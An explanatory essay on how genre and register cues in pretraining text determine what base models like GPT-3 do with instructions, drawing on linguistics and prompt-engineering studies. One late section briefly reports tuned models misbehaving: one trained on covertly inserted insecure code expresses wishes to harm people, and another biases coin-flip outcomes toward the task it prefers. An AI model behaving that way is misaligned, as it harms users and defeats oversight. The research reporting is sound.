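# How genre conventions in pretraining text shape what base models do with instructions

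## Base models, registers and genres

A base model is a large language model that has finished pretraining, the stage in which developers train it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Pretraining does not reward the model for answering questions or carrying out requests. Given some text, the model produces a continuation, and an instruction is just the opening of some document. "Explain how tides work" could open a homework thread on a forum, an exam paper, or a page of essay topics for schoolchildren. An explanation probably comes next in the thread, but another task is more likely in the exam paper or the page of topics. GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI released in 2020, followed a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more requests of the same kind.

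Linguists have long studied kinds of document as registers and genres, and their work offers a fairly exact way to describe what a prompt might be doing to a base model. How much of the models' behaviour this explains matters in practice. If a base model fails at a task because the prompt looked like the wrong kind of document, then a different prompt may fix the failure, the test that recorded it measured the wrong thing, and later training that fixes it may have taught the model less than it seems.

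### Predicting text and following instructions

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text x, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole continuation y, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, is the product of the single steps:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that came next in the training text. It does this by lowering the loss, which is the average of −log p over those tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each one. A token given probability 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, and one given 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. To generate text, software draws a token from the model's distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

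Recognising what kind of document a text is lowers the loss, even though this objective does not refer to document types. Once a text is clearly a recipe, for example, "tablespoon" is more likely to appear than "plaintiff". In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) count any use of earlier context that lowers the loss on later text as a form of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt while the weights stay fixed. On that view, inferring the document type and learning a translation task from three examples are both forms of in-context learning.

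Instruction tuning is further training on pairs of instructions and good responses. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built from GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from the mismatch just described between predicting the next token on a web page and following a user's instructions. A team of 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers instruction-tuned GPT-3 on these, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the tuned model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Post-training is the broader term for all training after pretraining, including both instruction tuning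 and reinforcement learning.

InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3, and instruction tuning still trains the model to predict tokens, but on different text. In the tuning data, a good response follows every request, which is far from true of the web. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues had to ask contractors to write the earliest instruction prompts because customers seldom sent such prompts to the ordinary GPT-3 models. Presumably people who used a base model every day had found that plain commands worked badly.

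### Register and genre in a recipe

Douglas Biber's *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988) looked for linguistic features that rise and fall together across many kinds of text, and explained the clusters by the situations in which people produce those texts. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad build on this by describing a register in terms of its situation of use, the features common throughout its texts, and the functional links between the two. The features follow from the situation. Face-to-face conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are present and interacting. A news reporter addresses nobody in particular, so news has few of these.

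Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, reproduce a recipe for scrambled eggs with tomatoes and basil from a Swedish food blog. In translation, the instructions are to whip the eggs, cream and spices, chop the tomatoes, and melt butter in a saucepan. The verbs are imperatives, the sentences are short, the nouns name things in a kitchen, and the quantities come in abbreviated units. These register features run through the whole text, and they suit a reader at a stove who needs the next action and the right amount.

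As a genre, the recipe is a complete document with conventional parts: the name of the dish, the ingredients with their amounts, then the steps. Biber and Conrad point out that genre features may occur only once in a text, often at the beginning or the end, and that they tend to be conventional, whereas register features are functional. The two can overlap, since a list of ingredients at the top is also useful for shopping. But a cook could manage with the amounts given only in the steps, as in many old cookbooks, and modern readers expect the list first because that is the convention.

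Genre theory studies where such conventions come from. John Swales, who worked on academic writing, defined a genre in 1990 as "a class of communicative events" whose members share communicative purposes, and broke it down into moves, stretches of text that each do one job. The introduction to a research article, for instance, typically describes a field, points out a gap in it and announces how the article will fill the gap. The rhetorician Carolyn Miller had gone further in her 1984 article "Genre as Social Action". Her university, NC State (2014), recounts that she wanted to define genres by what people do with them instead of by content or structure. In *Genre as Social Action (1984), Revisited 30 Years Later (2014)*, Miller restates her definition of a genre as a typified response to a recurrent situation. For example, people repeatedly need to tell strangers how to cook a dish, and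 the recipe is the established way to do it.

Miller argued that a shared form is not enough to make a genre. Her test case was the Environmental Impact Statement, which American law required for major federal projects from 1969. By 1975 agencies had produced some 10,000 of them. They were obviously similar in form and content, and the law defined the recurring situation they responded to. Miller concluded that they were still not a genre, because scientists, lawyers and administrators wanted incompatible things from them and the documents served no coherent purpose.

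For prompt writers, the useful difference between register and genre is how the evidence for each is spread through a text. Evidence of register builds up slowly, because a register is marked by the proportions of its features and hardly ever by a single one. Biber and Conrad note, for example, that conversation and news both contain nouns and pronouns, but in different amounts. Evidence of genre is concentrated in a few places, such as titles, headings and labels. The heading "Ingredients" almost certainly indicates a recipe, while one imperative sentence is weak evidence, since recipes, exam papers, assembly manuals and song lyrics all contain imperatives. A genre cue is a feature of a prompt that makes one kind of document more likely than another, and a bare instruction has very few of them.

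### The registers of the web

Much pretraining text comes from the web, and the standard scheme for classifying web registers comes from the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE). In *Exploring the composition of the searchable web*, Biber, Egbert and Davies collected 48,571 pages through Google searches for very common three-word sequences and paid 908 ordinary web users to classify them, with four people classifying each page. Agreement had been poor when the researchers asked people to name a page's register outright, so they instead asked, in order, whether the text began as speech or writing, whether several people took part, and what the text was for. The answers led to eight main registers and a longer list of subregisters. Henriksson and colleagues use a simplified version with 16 subregisters and nine main registers, the ninth being machine-translated text.

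Henriksson and colleagues also trained a classifier to apply the scheme automatically. Burchell and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, ran it over a large web collection they had built to train language models. The table gives their results for English.

| Main register | Subregisters | Share of HPLT English data |
| --- | --- | --- |
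| Informational description | encyclopedia article, research article, description of a thing or person, FAQ, legal terms | 27.1% |
| Narrative | news report, sports report, narrative blog | 18.1% |
| Informational persuasion | description with intent to sell, news and opinion blog or editorial | 10.8% |
| Interactive discussion | none | 6.5% |
| Opinion | review, opinion blog, religious blog or sermon, advice | 5.4% |
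| Machine-translated | none | 3.3% |
| How-to or instructions | recipe | 1.8% |
| Lyrical | none | 0.5% |
| Spoken | interview | 0.2% |
| More than one label | | 23.6% |
| No label | | 2.5% |

These shares depend heavily on how the pages were gathered. Narrative made up 31.2% of the Google sample and informational persuasion only about 1.6%. Henriksson and colleagues attribute most such differences to sampling, because Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training sets draw on, holds more commercial pages and legal notices than Google searches return. Counting tokens also changes the shares. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) found roughly seven times as much informational description as how-to text in a less filtered version of the same collection.

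Text in which one person asks and another replies is a small part of all this. Most of it falls under interactive discussion, with some more in FAQ pages. In the Google sample, discussion forums and question-and-answer forums made up almost 90% of the interactive discussion pages. The simplified scheme has no label for exam papers or lists of writing prompts, the documents a bare instruction most resembles, so the available counts don't show how common they are. The missing labels are not a defect, because a register can be as broad as "textbooks" or as narrow as the methods sections of medical articles, depending on what one is studying.

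Human readers also have trouble separating the categories. At least three of the four raters agreed on the main register for just under 70% of pages, and on the subregister for about 51%. The Swedish recipe, for example, opens with a story about picking berries and turns into a standard recipe halfway down. Henriksson and colleagues found that their classifiers all stopped improving at about the same level. Removing documents with uncertain labels raised their results to over 90% on a standard accuracy score. They conclude that the ambiguity is in the web text rather than the classifiers. A theory in which each prompt picks out exactly one genre would therefore assume clearer genre boundaries than the training text has.

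### The selection idea as a formula

A mixture avoids that demand. Let g stand for a genre. Then

p(y|x) = Σ_g p(g|x) × p(y|x, g)

where the sum runs over all genres. The probability of continuation y after prompt x is an average of what would follow in each genre, weighted by how probable the genre is given the prompt. Bayes' rule gives the weights: p(g|x) is proportional to p(g) × p(x|g), which is how common the genre is in the training text times how often that genre contains text like the prompt.

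To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that lists of writing prompts make up 1% of the training text and question-and-answer pages 4%, ignoring everything else. A bare line like "Explain X" has probability 0.010 in a list of writing prompts and 0.001 on a question-and-answer page, where people phrase things as questions and add some background. The weights are then 0.01 × 0.010 = 0.0001 for the list and 0.04 × 0.001 = 0.00004 for the question-and-answer page. Given that line, the list is 2.5 times as likely, even though question-and-answer pages are four times as common in the training text.

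Suppose the next line is the label "Answer:", which follows such a line with probability 0.001 in a list of writing prompts and 0.3 on a question-and-answer page. The weights become 0.0000001 and 0.000012. The label has multiplied the odds in favour of the answer page by 300, to 120 to 1.

Suppose also that an explanation comes next 2% of the time in the list and 90% of the time on the answer page. After the bare line, the chance of an explanation is (5/7 × 0.02) + (2/7 × 0.90), or about 27%. With the label, holding the 2% and 90% fixed, it is about 89%. The imaginary model is equally good at explaining X in both cases, but a test with the bare line would show a success rate under a third of that with the labelled prompt. The generated text also feeds back into the prompt. If the first generated line is another writing topic, it becomes part of x and makes the list still more probable.

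*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a theory of how a model infers what sort of text it is in and predicts accordingly. It uses the same formula, with a hidden "concept" in place of genre. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues with being the first to interpret in-context learning this way. Their running example is the short Wikipedia biography, which tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", resembles no real document, because biographies do not jump from one person's nationality to the next person's name. GPT-3 still gives "Polish" the highest probability. According to the theory, this is because the examples share a concept found in GPT-3's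 pretraining text.

Xie and colleagues prove a version of this for synthetic training documents. Each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process that steps through unseen states and emits a token at each, and the concept sets the probabilities of the steps. As examples are added to the prompt, the weight of each wrong concept shrinks towards zero relative to the right one, provided each example carries more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples destroy. The researchers also trained small models on such data and found that accuracy improved with more examples and with longer ones. The effect depended on the training documents having concepts.

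It is uncertain how far this result carries over to genres in GPT-3. The proof assumes a model that fits its training distribution perfectly. It also assumes that the separators between examples are not much more likely under one concept than another, but a label like "Answer:" matters because it is far more likely in some genres than in others. In the synthetic experiments, larger models also learned better from prompts than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which a theory about the training distribution alone cannot explain.

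Some evidence counts against real models being Bayesian learners. Suppose a Bayesian learner is predicting items in a sequence whose order does not matter. If it generates more items from its own predictions and reads them back, its predictions may change in any one run, but on average they should stay the same, because it has received no new information. Statisticians call this the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to build statistical models, cites a test in which language models violated it. So the formula is best taken as a description of behaviour, and nobody has shown that a base model contains a list of weighted genres.

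As a description it is also hard to refute, because one can split any probability into a weighted average over categories of one's choosing. It becomes testable only if one adds the claim that a fairly small set of recognisable genres accounts for the responses to a large range of prompts. Lampinen and colleagues collect several results consistent with this claim. Base models adapt to a plain instruction such as "Translate English to French", sometimes almost as well as to worked examples. In one experiment, a prefix describing a masterful French translator worked better than a simple prompt of examples. In another, a list of problems without solutions improved a model's performance on further problems. For familiar material such as maths problem sheets, this is probably because the list brings up skills the model already has. However, none of these experiments was designed to test genre,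 and a cue to the topic or the level of skill would explain the results about as well.

### Form without purpose

Scholars of rhetoric make a different complaint, that "genre" is the wrong word for what a language model reproduces. In *Is Genre Enough?*, Omizo and Hart-Davidson (2024) argue that readers recognise ChatGPT's prose as an essay or a report, yet often find it mediocre, because it is only generic. It has the features of a genre at the expected frequencies but lacks what the Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin called addressivity, a writer's orientation towards particular readers in a particular situation. *Simulated Social Action*, an article on AI-written literary criticism, similarly finds that the text has many of the genre's rhetorical features but does not perform the social action that defines the genre.

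Both arguments concern tuned chatbots, and Omizo and Hart-Davidson hedge theirs with the word "currently", but the arguments apply at least as strongly to base models. By Miller's definition, a base model that continues a list of essay topics is not setting anybody an essay. The formula still holds, because it needs only the forms of documents and their frequencies. In the formula, "genre" means a statistical pattern that genres in Miller's sense have left in text. But the objection does matter for bare instructions. A person who types "Explain how tides work" wants an explanation, and a human reader would gather that from the situation. A base model has only the text of the prompt, which doesn't indicate this purpose unless its form does.

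### Three readings of the evidence

When changing the prompt changes what a base model does, one interpretation is that the new prompt has selected a different genre. The change alters p(g|x), the probability of genre g given prompt x, but not the model's abilities within each genre. This interpretation predicts that cues from the same kind of document should be roughly interchangeable, so "Answer:" and "A:" should have about the same effect. Unwanted continuations should be competent examples of some genre, such as a good list of essay topics. Training a model on different proportions of genres should also change which prompts work.

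On a more deflationary reading, the model reacts to surface patterns, meaning particular strings, separators and spacings, with no coherent genre behind them. Two prompts that any reader would assign to the same kind of document could then give very different results, and failures need not look like good examples of any genre. One could always save the genre account by saying that a colon followed by a space marks a different genre from a colon alone, but then "genre" would no longer explain anything.

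On both readings, instruction tuning leaves the model's abilities unchanged. The remaining possibility is that tuning changes what a model can do, in which case no prompt would make the base model perform as well as the tuned one. This is hard to prove, because failing to find such a prompt does not show that none exists. For example, when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt, which shows several worked examples first, contractors' preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71%. The preference that remained could reflect an ability that GPT-3 lacked or a better prompt that nobody had tried.

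## A bare request to GPT-3

OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, compares it with GPT-3 on a single prompt, "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old," followed by three more lines making the same request about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT generated an answer about people going to the moon, taking pictures and sending them back to earth.

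Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave essentially the genre explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He described GPT-3 as trying to guess a pattern, as if the prompt were text on a random web page.

The full output supports this reading better than the shortened version that now circulates. *Instructions and Alignment* (O'Connor, 2025), a set of lecture slides, reproduces a draft textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin that keeps only the line about gravity, which on its own could be a garbled copy of the prompt. The full output has four lines that repeat the prompt's wording and age but change the popular science topic, which makes it recognisable as a list of exercises, and a fairly good one.

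The same chapter has another failed request that fits this pattern less well. After "Translate to French: The small dog", the output was "The small dog crossed the road." A list of translation exercises would have continued with another phrase, but the model wrote an ordinary English sentence, as though the words before the colon had no effect.

### Tasks with no answer on the page

Bare imperatives appear mostly in documents that assign work to the reader. A worksheet leaves a blank space under each task, a list of writing prompts gives the reader ideas to start from, and an assignment page tells students where to hand in their essays. If answers exist, they are often in a separate key at the back of the book or in the teacher's copy. So the text after a task is usually another task. Everyday experience with school materials makes this plausible, but the register counts can't confirm it.

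Ouyang and colleagues print GPT-3's output for twelve other prompts, so readers can check whether the moon landing list was a fluke. The last column of the table gives the kind of document each output most resembles.

| Prompt | What GPT-3 produced | Resembles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog | Three more requests for stories | List of writing prompts |
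| The same request in Swedish | More writing tasks, some about the reader's own life | List of writing prompts |
| Definition of "serendipity", then an instruction to use it in a sentence | Three more definitions of "serendipity", each with the same instruction | Vocabulary exercise |
| Instruction to write two bullet points, then a news article on unemployment | More of the article | News report |
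| Instruction to write a shopping list, then an unfinished recipe | The baking step | Recipe |
| Request to describe some code, ending in the label "Description:" | A description | Programming tutorial |
| News article, then three numbered questions | Three numbered answers | Comprehension exercise with answers |
| Question beginning "ELI5" | A long answer beginning "ANSWER:" | Advice article |
| Question about how to shoplift | Four more questions in quotation marks | List of questions |
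| Question about a list in some code | Four answer options and no answer | Multiple-choice exam |
| Question about why one should eat socks after meditating | Another question, then answers | Question-and-answer page |
| Question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin | A wrong answer | Question-and-answer page |

The "ELI5" question is the closest comparison to the moon landing prompt, since both ask for an explanation suited to a small child. "ELI5" stands for "explain like I'm five", a label from the forum site Reddit, where people post questions under it and others reply. GPT-3 answered the question with the forum label but extended the moon landing prompt, which looked like an exercise. Its answer to the ELI5 question turned into a web article after a few sentences, with a statement of the article's goal and a list of causes of stress.

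The recipe text broke off before the dish went into the oven, and GPT-3 supplied the missing step instead of a shopping list. InstructGPT also supplied the missing step before listing the ingredients, so tuning had evidently not removed the tendency to finish an unfinished document.

### Cues that worked

Other prompts made base models carry out tasks without any tuning. Most of them borrow a convention from a kind of document where the desired output would come next. The best-known early example is "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", which people put at the end of long forum posts before a summary of a sentence or two.

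In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues prompted GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:" after them. They generated 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences as the summary. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. The average score was 21.40 with the cue and 15.03 without it.

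That gap shows that adding five characters and a colon changed GPT-2's output, but it is much weaker evidence that GPT-2 could summarise. Three random sentences from the article scored 20.98, and the first three sentences scored 31.55. Without the cue, GPT-2 presumably continued the story, and new material shares fewer words with a summary than material repeated from the article does. Much of the 6.4-point gain could therefore come from repeating any of the article's content. Radford and colleagues found that the outputs looked like summaries but often confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash.

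The cue also came from a different genre than the text it followed, since news articles do not normally end with "TL;DR:". If a prompt selected one whole genre, this mixture of newspaper and forum should have worked poorly. It seems more likely that the label itself raised the probability of a summary, whatever came before it.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, specified every task through text alone. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contains only a task description. The one-shot setting adds one demonstration, and the few-shot setting typically adds 10 to 100, as many as fit into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. The paper's illustration is a translation prompt that begins with the description "Translate English to French", continues with pairs such as "sea otter => loutre de mer", and ends with "cheese =>", leaving out the French. This is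 the layout of a bilingual glossary, where the text after the arrow is nearly always the same term in the other language.

Radford and colleagues had already tried a similar layout on GPT-2, with an equals sign between the sentences. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation, GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French and 11.5 from French into English. Its training text contained only about 10 megabytes of French, because the researchers had filtered out non-English pages. Nearly all the translation examples they print from that text are in running prose, such as a quotation from a Canadian politician followed by "which translates as" and the English. If those examples are typical, GPT-2 learned what little translation it could do from one kind of writing and used it in another, so abilities are less separated by genre than the formula might suggest.

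GPT-3's translation scores are the clearest sign that a base model can fail a request even when it has the ability to do the task. Ouyang and colleagues gave it an instruction to translate from French into English, followed by the label "French:", the sentence, and the label "English:". GPT-3 scored 38.9 BLEU with no demonstrations and 39.9 with fifteen. With no demonstrations, InstructGPT scored lower, at 34.3. The comparison with "The small dog" is loose, because that request went from English into French, and Ouyang and colleagues did not run their test without the labels. But GPT-3 clearly has some skill at translation, and a badly chosen prompt can fail to bring it out.

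People who worked with GPT-3 seem to have chosen genres deliberately. For a test on what pronouns refer to, Ouyang and colleagues headed the prompt "Final Exam with Answer Key". This was a clever choice because an exam with a key is one of the few kinds of exam paper that contain the answers. Their appendix also lists typical prompts from customers. InstructGPT's users would write "Summarize this for a second-grade student", followed by the text. A prompt for GPT-3 presented the same task as an anecdote in which a second grader asked what a passage meant, the passage followed, and the writer "rephrased it for him in plain terms". The prompt ended with a colon where the rephrasing should begin. A person would find the command clearer, but few continuations other than a rephrasing would fit the anecdote.

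### Counting questions in the training text

All these explanations appeal to what is common in the training text, which Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022) measured in *Ask Me Anything*. They worked with GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a public text collection. In a random 2% sample of the Pile, open questions such as "Who …?" or "Is …?" were about 1,000 times as common as instructions to output "True or False" or "Yes or No".

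They then rewrote the prompts for three standard language tests. In CB and RTE, the model judges whether a statement follows from a passage, and in WSC it identifies what a pronoun refers to. The original prompts, taken from the GPT-3 paper, allow only a few words as answers. In WSC, for instance, the model reads that "his" refers to Mark and answers true or false. In the rewritten version, the model answers the question "What does 'his' refer to?" and the researchers check whether the answer is Mark. Arora and colleagues also tried a cloze format, in which the model fills in missing text, and calibration, which keeps the restrictive prompt but corrects for the model's bias toward certain answer words.

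| Prompt format | CB | WSC | RTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrictive, 8 demonstrations | 22.0% | 50.0% | 53.0% |
| Restrictive with calibration | 58.9% | not applicable | 59.2% |
| Cloze | 48.2% | 56.0% | 62.5% |
| Open question | 83.3% | 69.2% | 62.0% |

Average accuracy rose from 41.7% with restrictive prompts to 71.5% with open questions. With restrictive prompts, GPT-J scored at or near chance on WSC and RTE and below chance on CB, so anyone who used only that format would have concluded that the model could not do the tasks. CB accounts for about two thirds of the total gain.

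Calibration leaves the prompt's layout and wording unchanged, yet it recovers about 60% of the open question's gain on CB and nearly 70% on RTE. Much of the trouble with the restrictive prompts was therefore a bias towards particular answer words. Arora and colleagues suspect that this bias also comes from pretraining, since "yes" and "no" differ widely in frequency in the Pile, as do "True" and "False". That would be an effect of word frequency in the training text rather than genre. Calibration still left a gap of 24 points on CB, which something about the open question must explain.

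The count of 1,000 to 1 also doesn't bear directly on genre, because it covers phrasings wherever they occur. A rhetorical question in an editorial counts as much as a question on a help page with a reply under it, but testing the genre account requires knowing how often an answer comes next. Being ordinary text is not enough to make a prompt work. Completing a sentence is about as close to pretraining as a task can get, yet the cloze format did worse than the open question on CB and WSC.

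Arora and colleagues built a general method on these results. The model turns each test item into a question and then answers it, and the researchers repeat this with different demonstrations and combine the answers. Across 14 models, the method beat a few-shot prompt by 10.2 percentage points on average, and GPT-J matched or beat the published few-shot scores of GPT-3, a model about 30 times its size, on 15 of 20 tests. These gains mix the effect of the format with the effect of combining several answers, so the three rewritten tests are better evidence about format. The gains were largest where the prompt already contained the information needed and smaller on tests of factual recall, which is consistent with a better format bringing out skills but not supplying facts the model never learned.

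### Predicting which requests fail

The genre account is useful only if it can predict which prompts will get an answer. A simple rule would be to look at how the prompt ends and ask what usually follows such an ending.

The rule does fairly well on the twelve prompts in the table. Three end in a bare imperative, and GPT-3 continued all three with more tasks. Two end in the middle of a news article or a recipe, and GPT-3 continued both. Three have a label or layout associated with answers, and GPT-3 answered them all. The last four are plain questions. The rule makes no definite prediction for these because questions occur in almost every kind of document, and GPT-3's outputs were mixed. Ouyang and colleagues report that it answered the one about code roughly half the time in repeated samples.

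But it is easy to write a rule that fits twelve known results. The three numbered questions after the news article could just as well have been a worksheet with blank spaces, so the genre account would also have explained a fourth question from GPT-3. To test the account properly, someone would choose the prompts first, search the training text for similar passages, measure how often an answer follows, and only then run the model. Arora and colleagues come closest, but they made their count to explain scores they already had, and they did not count what follows each question.

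These outputs also test the prediction that unwanted continuations are competent examples of some genre. The moon landing list fits the prediction, but the "serendipity" exercise does not. A real vocabulary exercise would move on to another word, and GPT-3 gave three poor definitions of the same one. The multiple-choice question about code has the right layout, but none of its four options is correct. Both failures might come from a weak model writing in a genre badly, though the repeated definitions look more like copying a surface pattern.

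These examples don't establish how often GPT-3 fails, because OpenAI's researchers picked the prompts, several of them specifically to show off InstructGPT, and the appendix prints only one GPT-3 output for each. The models date from 2019 to 2021 and were trained on text written before chatbots were in wide use. Newer base models can behave very differently, and the Qwen2.5 maths models of 2024 do best on bare questions. An output that ignores a request is also weak evidence of what the model has learned, since later work found that base models rank the right response to an instruction above a wrong one.

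Some evidence suggests that InstructGPT's advantage went beyond recognising requests. Ouyang and colleagues repeated their comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, most of which were not plain commands, and the results hardly changed. If GPT-3's only problem had been commands that looked like exercise sheets, its disadvantage should have shrunk. However, the contractors judged truthfulness and general helpfulness as well as whether the output did the task, so their preference doesn't show whether GPT-3 lacked an ability. OpenAI thought that tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities that were hard to reach by prompting, because tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

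The few-shot prompt that narrowed InstructGPT's lead came from a competition between two of the researchers. Each spent an hour trying out openings on GPT-3, so a better prompt may well exist.

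## Requests written as a conversation transcript

Most prompts that worked on GPT-3 were made for a single task, such as a glossary for translation or an exam with an answer key for working out what a pronoun refers to. A conversation transcript suits more tasks, because people ask each other for nearly anything. Whatever the first speaker requests, the document should continue with the other speaker's reply.

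*Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24* (2025), a programmer's blog post, uses a typical transcript prompt. The prompt opens with "This is a transcript of a conversation between a helpful bot" and a human, and adds that the bot is very intelligent and always gives a useful reply. The next line has the label "User" and a request for a synonym for "bright". The last line contains only "Bot" and a colon.

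### From heading to reply

Each part of the prompt changes what is likely to come next. The heading makes a transcript more probable than a worksheet, so another task on the next line becomes less likely. The "User" label turns the request into something one person says to another, and people mostly respond to requests. The response may be a joke or a refusal, so the heading also describes the bot as always answering. The final label marks the start of the bot's turn, so nearly all the probability goes to things the bot might say.

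Nothing in the prompt marks the end of the reply. Transcripts rarely end after one exchange, so after the bot's answer the model will most likely write another "User" label and question. Developers therefore set a stop sequence, a string that makes the software end generation when the model produces it.

The blog post shows both effects in Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a 600-million-parameter base model that Alibaba released in 2025. When asked for a synonym for "bright", the model answered "Brightness is a synonym for illumination", then generated a user turn with the same request and repeated its answer. The programmer replaced that user turn with a request for an antonym of "complicated". The model answered that complicated is an antonym for simple, then generated a user question about reality and fiction.

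Four sizes of GPT-2 did much worse on the first prompt. The smallest alternated the two labels with no text after them, the next produced "Bright is a synonym for bright", and the largest filled both speakers' turns with question marks. All four reproduced the layout of a transcript, but none gave a usable answer. In terms of the mixture formula, they identified the right genre but predicted text within it poorly. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the largest GPT-2 has more than twice as many parameters as the Qwen model.

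This small demonstration uses one opening request and has no run without the heading. Qwen's first reply is on topic but incorrect, since "brightness" is a noun and "bright" is an adjective. The post shows that a small modern base model can keep up an exchange of questions and answers, but not that the heading was responsible. A run without the heading would be useful, because the Qwen2.5 maths models score lower with the R1 template, a similar heading, than with a bare question.

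Speaker labels alone are often not enough to get a usable reply from a base model. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) gave three recent base models requests for personal advice in a plain question-and-answer format. An automated judge kept only replies that were coherent, addressed the situation and didn't run on into invented turns. Between 15% and 48% of the base models' replies passed, depending on the model and question set, while most of the tuned versions passed over 90% of the time. For a different test, the researchers wrote a filter that cuts a reply off at any of several dozen strings, including labels for users, students, teachers, patients and doctors, as well as "Exercise" and "Article". These strings suggest what kinds of documents they expected a reply to turn into.

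### Fourteen sample conversations

Anthropic had tried a much longer transcript prompt in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which placed 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, before each user's request. In every conversation, a polite assistant gives a human accurate help. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations ad hoc, before any of the tests existed. The models had up to 52 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. The stop sequence was "Human:", so generation ended when a model started to write the user's next turn.

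Askell and colleagues had contractors chat with pairs of models and pick the more helpful and honest reply. They left out models with no prompt, because these would probably not keep to the dialogue format. A prompt with one sample conversation seemed to do worse than the full set of 14, although the later URIAL prompts get good results with only a few examples.

On other tests, the researchers could compare the same model with and without the prompt. They wrote about 200 pairs of responses and checked whether the model gave the better one a higher probability. The prompt raised the scores, and larger models gained more. Scores on avoiding harm also rose, even though the assistant in the sample conversations never refuses a dangerous request. Askell and colleagues attribute this to the "personality" that the prompt conveys. However, the genre could have the same effect, because exchanges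 in which a courteous expert helps a stranger seldom contain instructions for hurting people, whoever the expert is.

The prompt did little damage to the larger models' abilities. On two Python coding tests, it lowered the smaller models' scores and raised those of the two largest. Askell and colleagues still expected prompting to have serious limits, because it might only lead models to imitate the training text. For example, a model might imply that it can book a flight, as a helpful person in a transcript could.

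They also found a way to build the prompt into the model. Ordinary training on the 14 conversations would have taught the model to expect those conversations. Instead, they trained a model that did not see the prompt to match the probabilities of one that did. If C is the prompt, X is text from a large collection, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the new one, training minimises

D_KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X))

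where D_KL measures how far the second distribution is from the first. Askell and colleagues call this context distillation. On many of their tests the new model did about as well as the prompted one, though contractors preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time. Context distillation is an unusually clear case of post-training that adds no ability, because its only target is what the base model already does with a certain prompt.

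### Selecting a speaker

The heading of a transcript describes a person as well as a document, and on one influential view the person is what matters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), writing for Anthropic, present this view in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit it to earlier writers. They claim that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, or characters based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. This helps with prediction because it is easier to guess what someone will write next with some idea of what they want and believe. They also claim that post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, and that users mostly deal with this character.

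Most of the evidence concerns tuned models. Researchers have found that training a model to slip insecure code into its answers can make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This doesn't happen when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is the same in both cases, but it implies different things about the person who wrote it. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When a prompt told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training included no examples of this. Assistants also sometimes describe themselves as human. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer.

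The most relevant evidence for base models is work cited by Marks and colleagues that located an "Assistant Axis" in models' internal activity. This is a direction that tracks how much a model is behaving as an AI assistant. The base versions of the same models already have this axis, where it seems to represent helpful, professional kinds of people. If so, a transcript prompt roughly selects the sort of character that post-training later makes the default.

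Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory covers. Some of the assistant's goals might belong to the underlying model and not to any persona. A small share of tuned models' internal features are also missing from base models. Features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence towards the theory.

In one of their own experiments, tuning also affected text outside the Assistant's turns. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a task the model prefers and one it avoids. In one example, the model wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Its base model typically wrote each outcome about half the time.

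The theory is also hard to refute, for much the same reason as the genre formula. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it said no and then reversed itself within a few lines. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to portray a consistent character and failing. That may be right, but the same explanation could be given for almost any behaviour that no person would show.

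### Speaker or document

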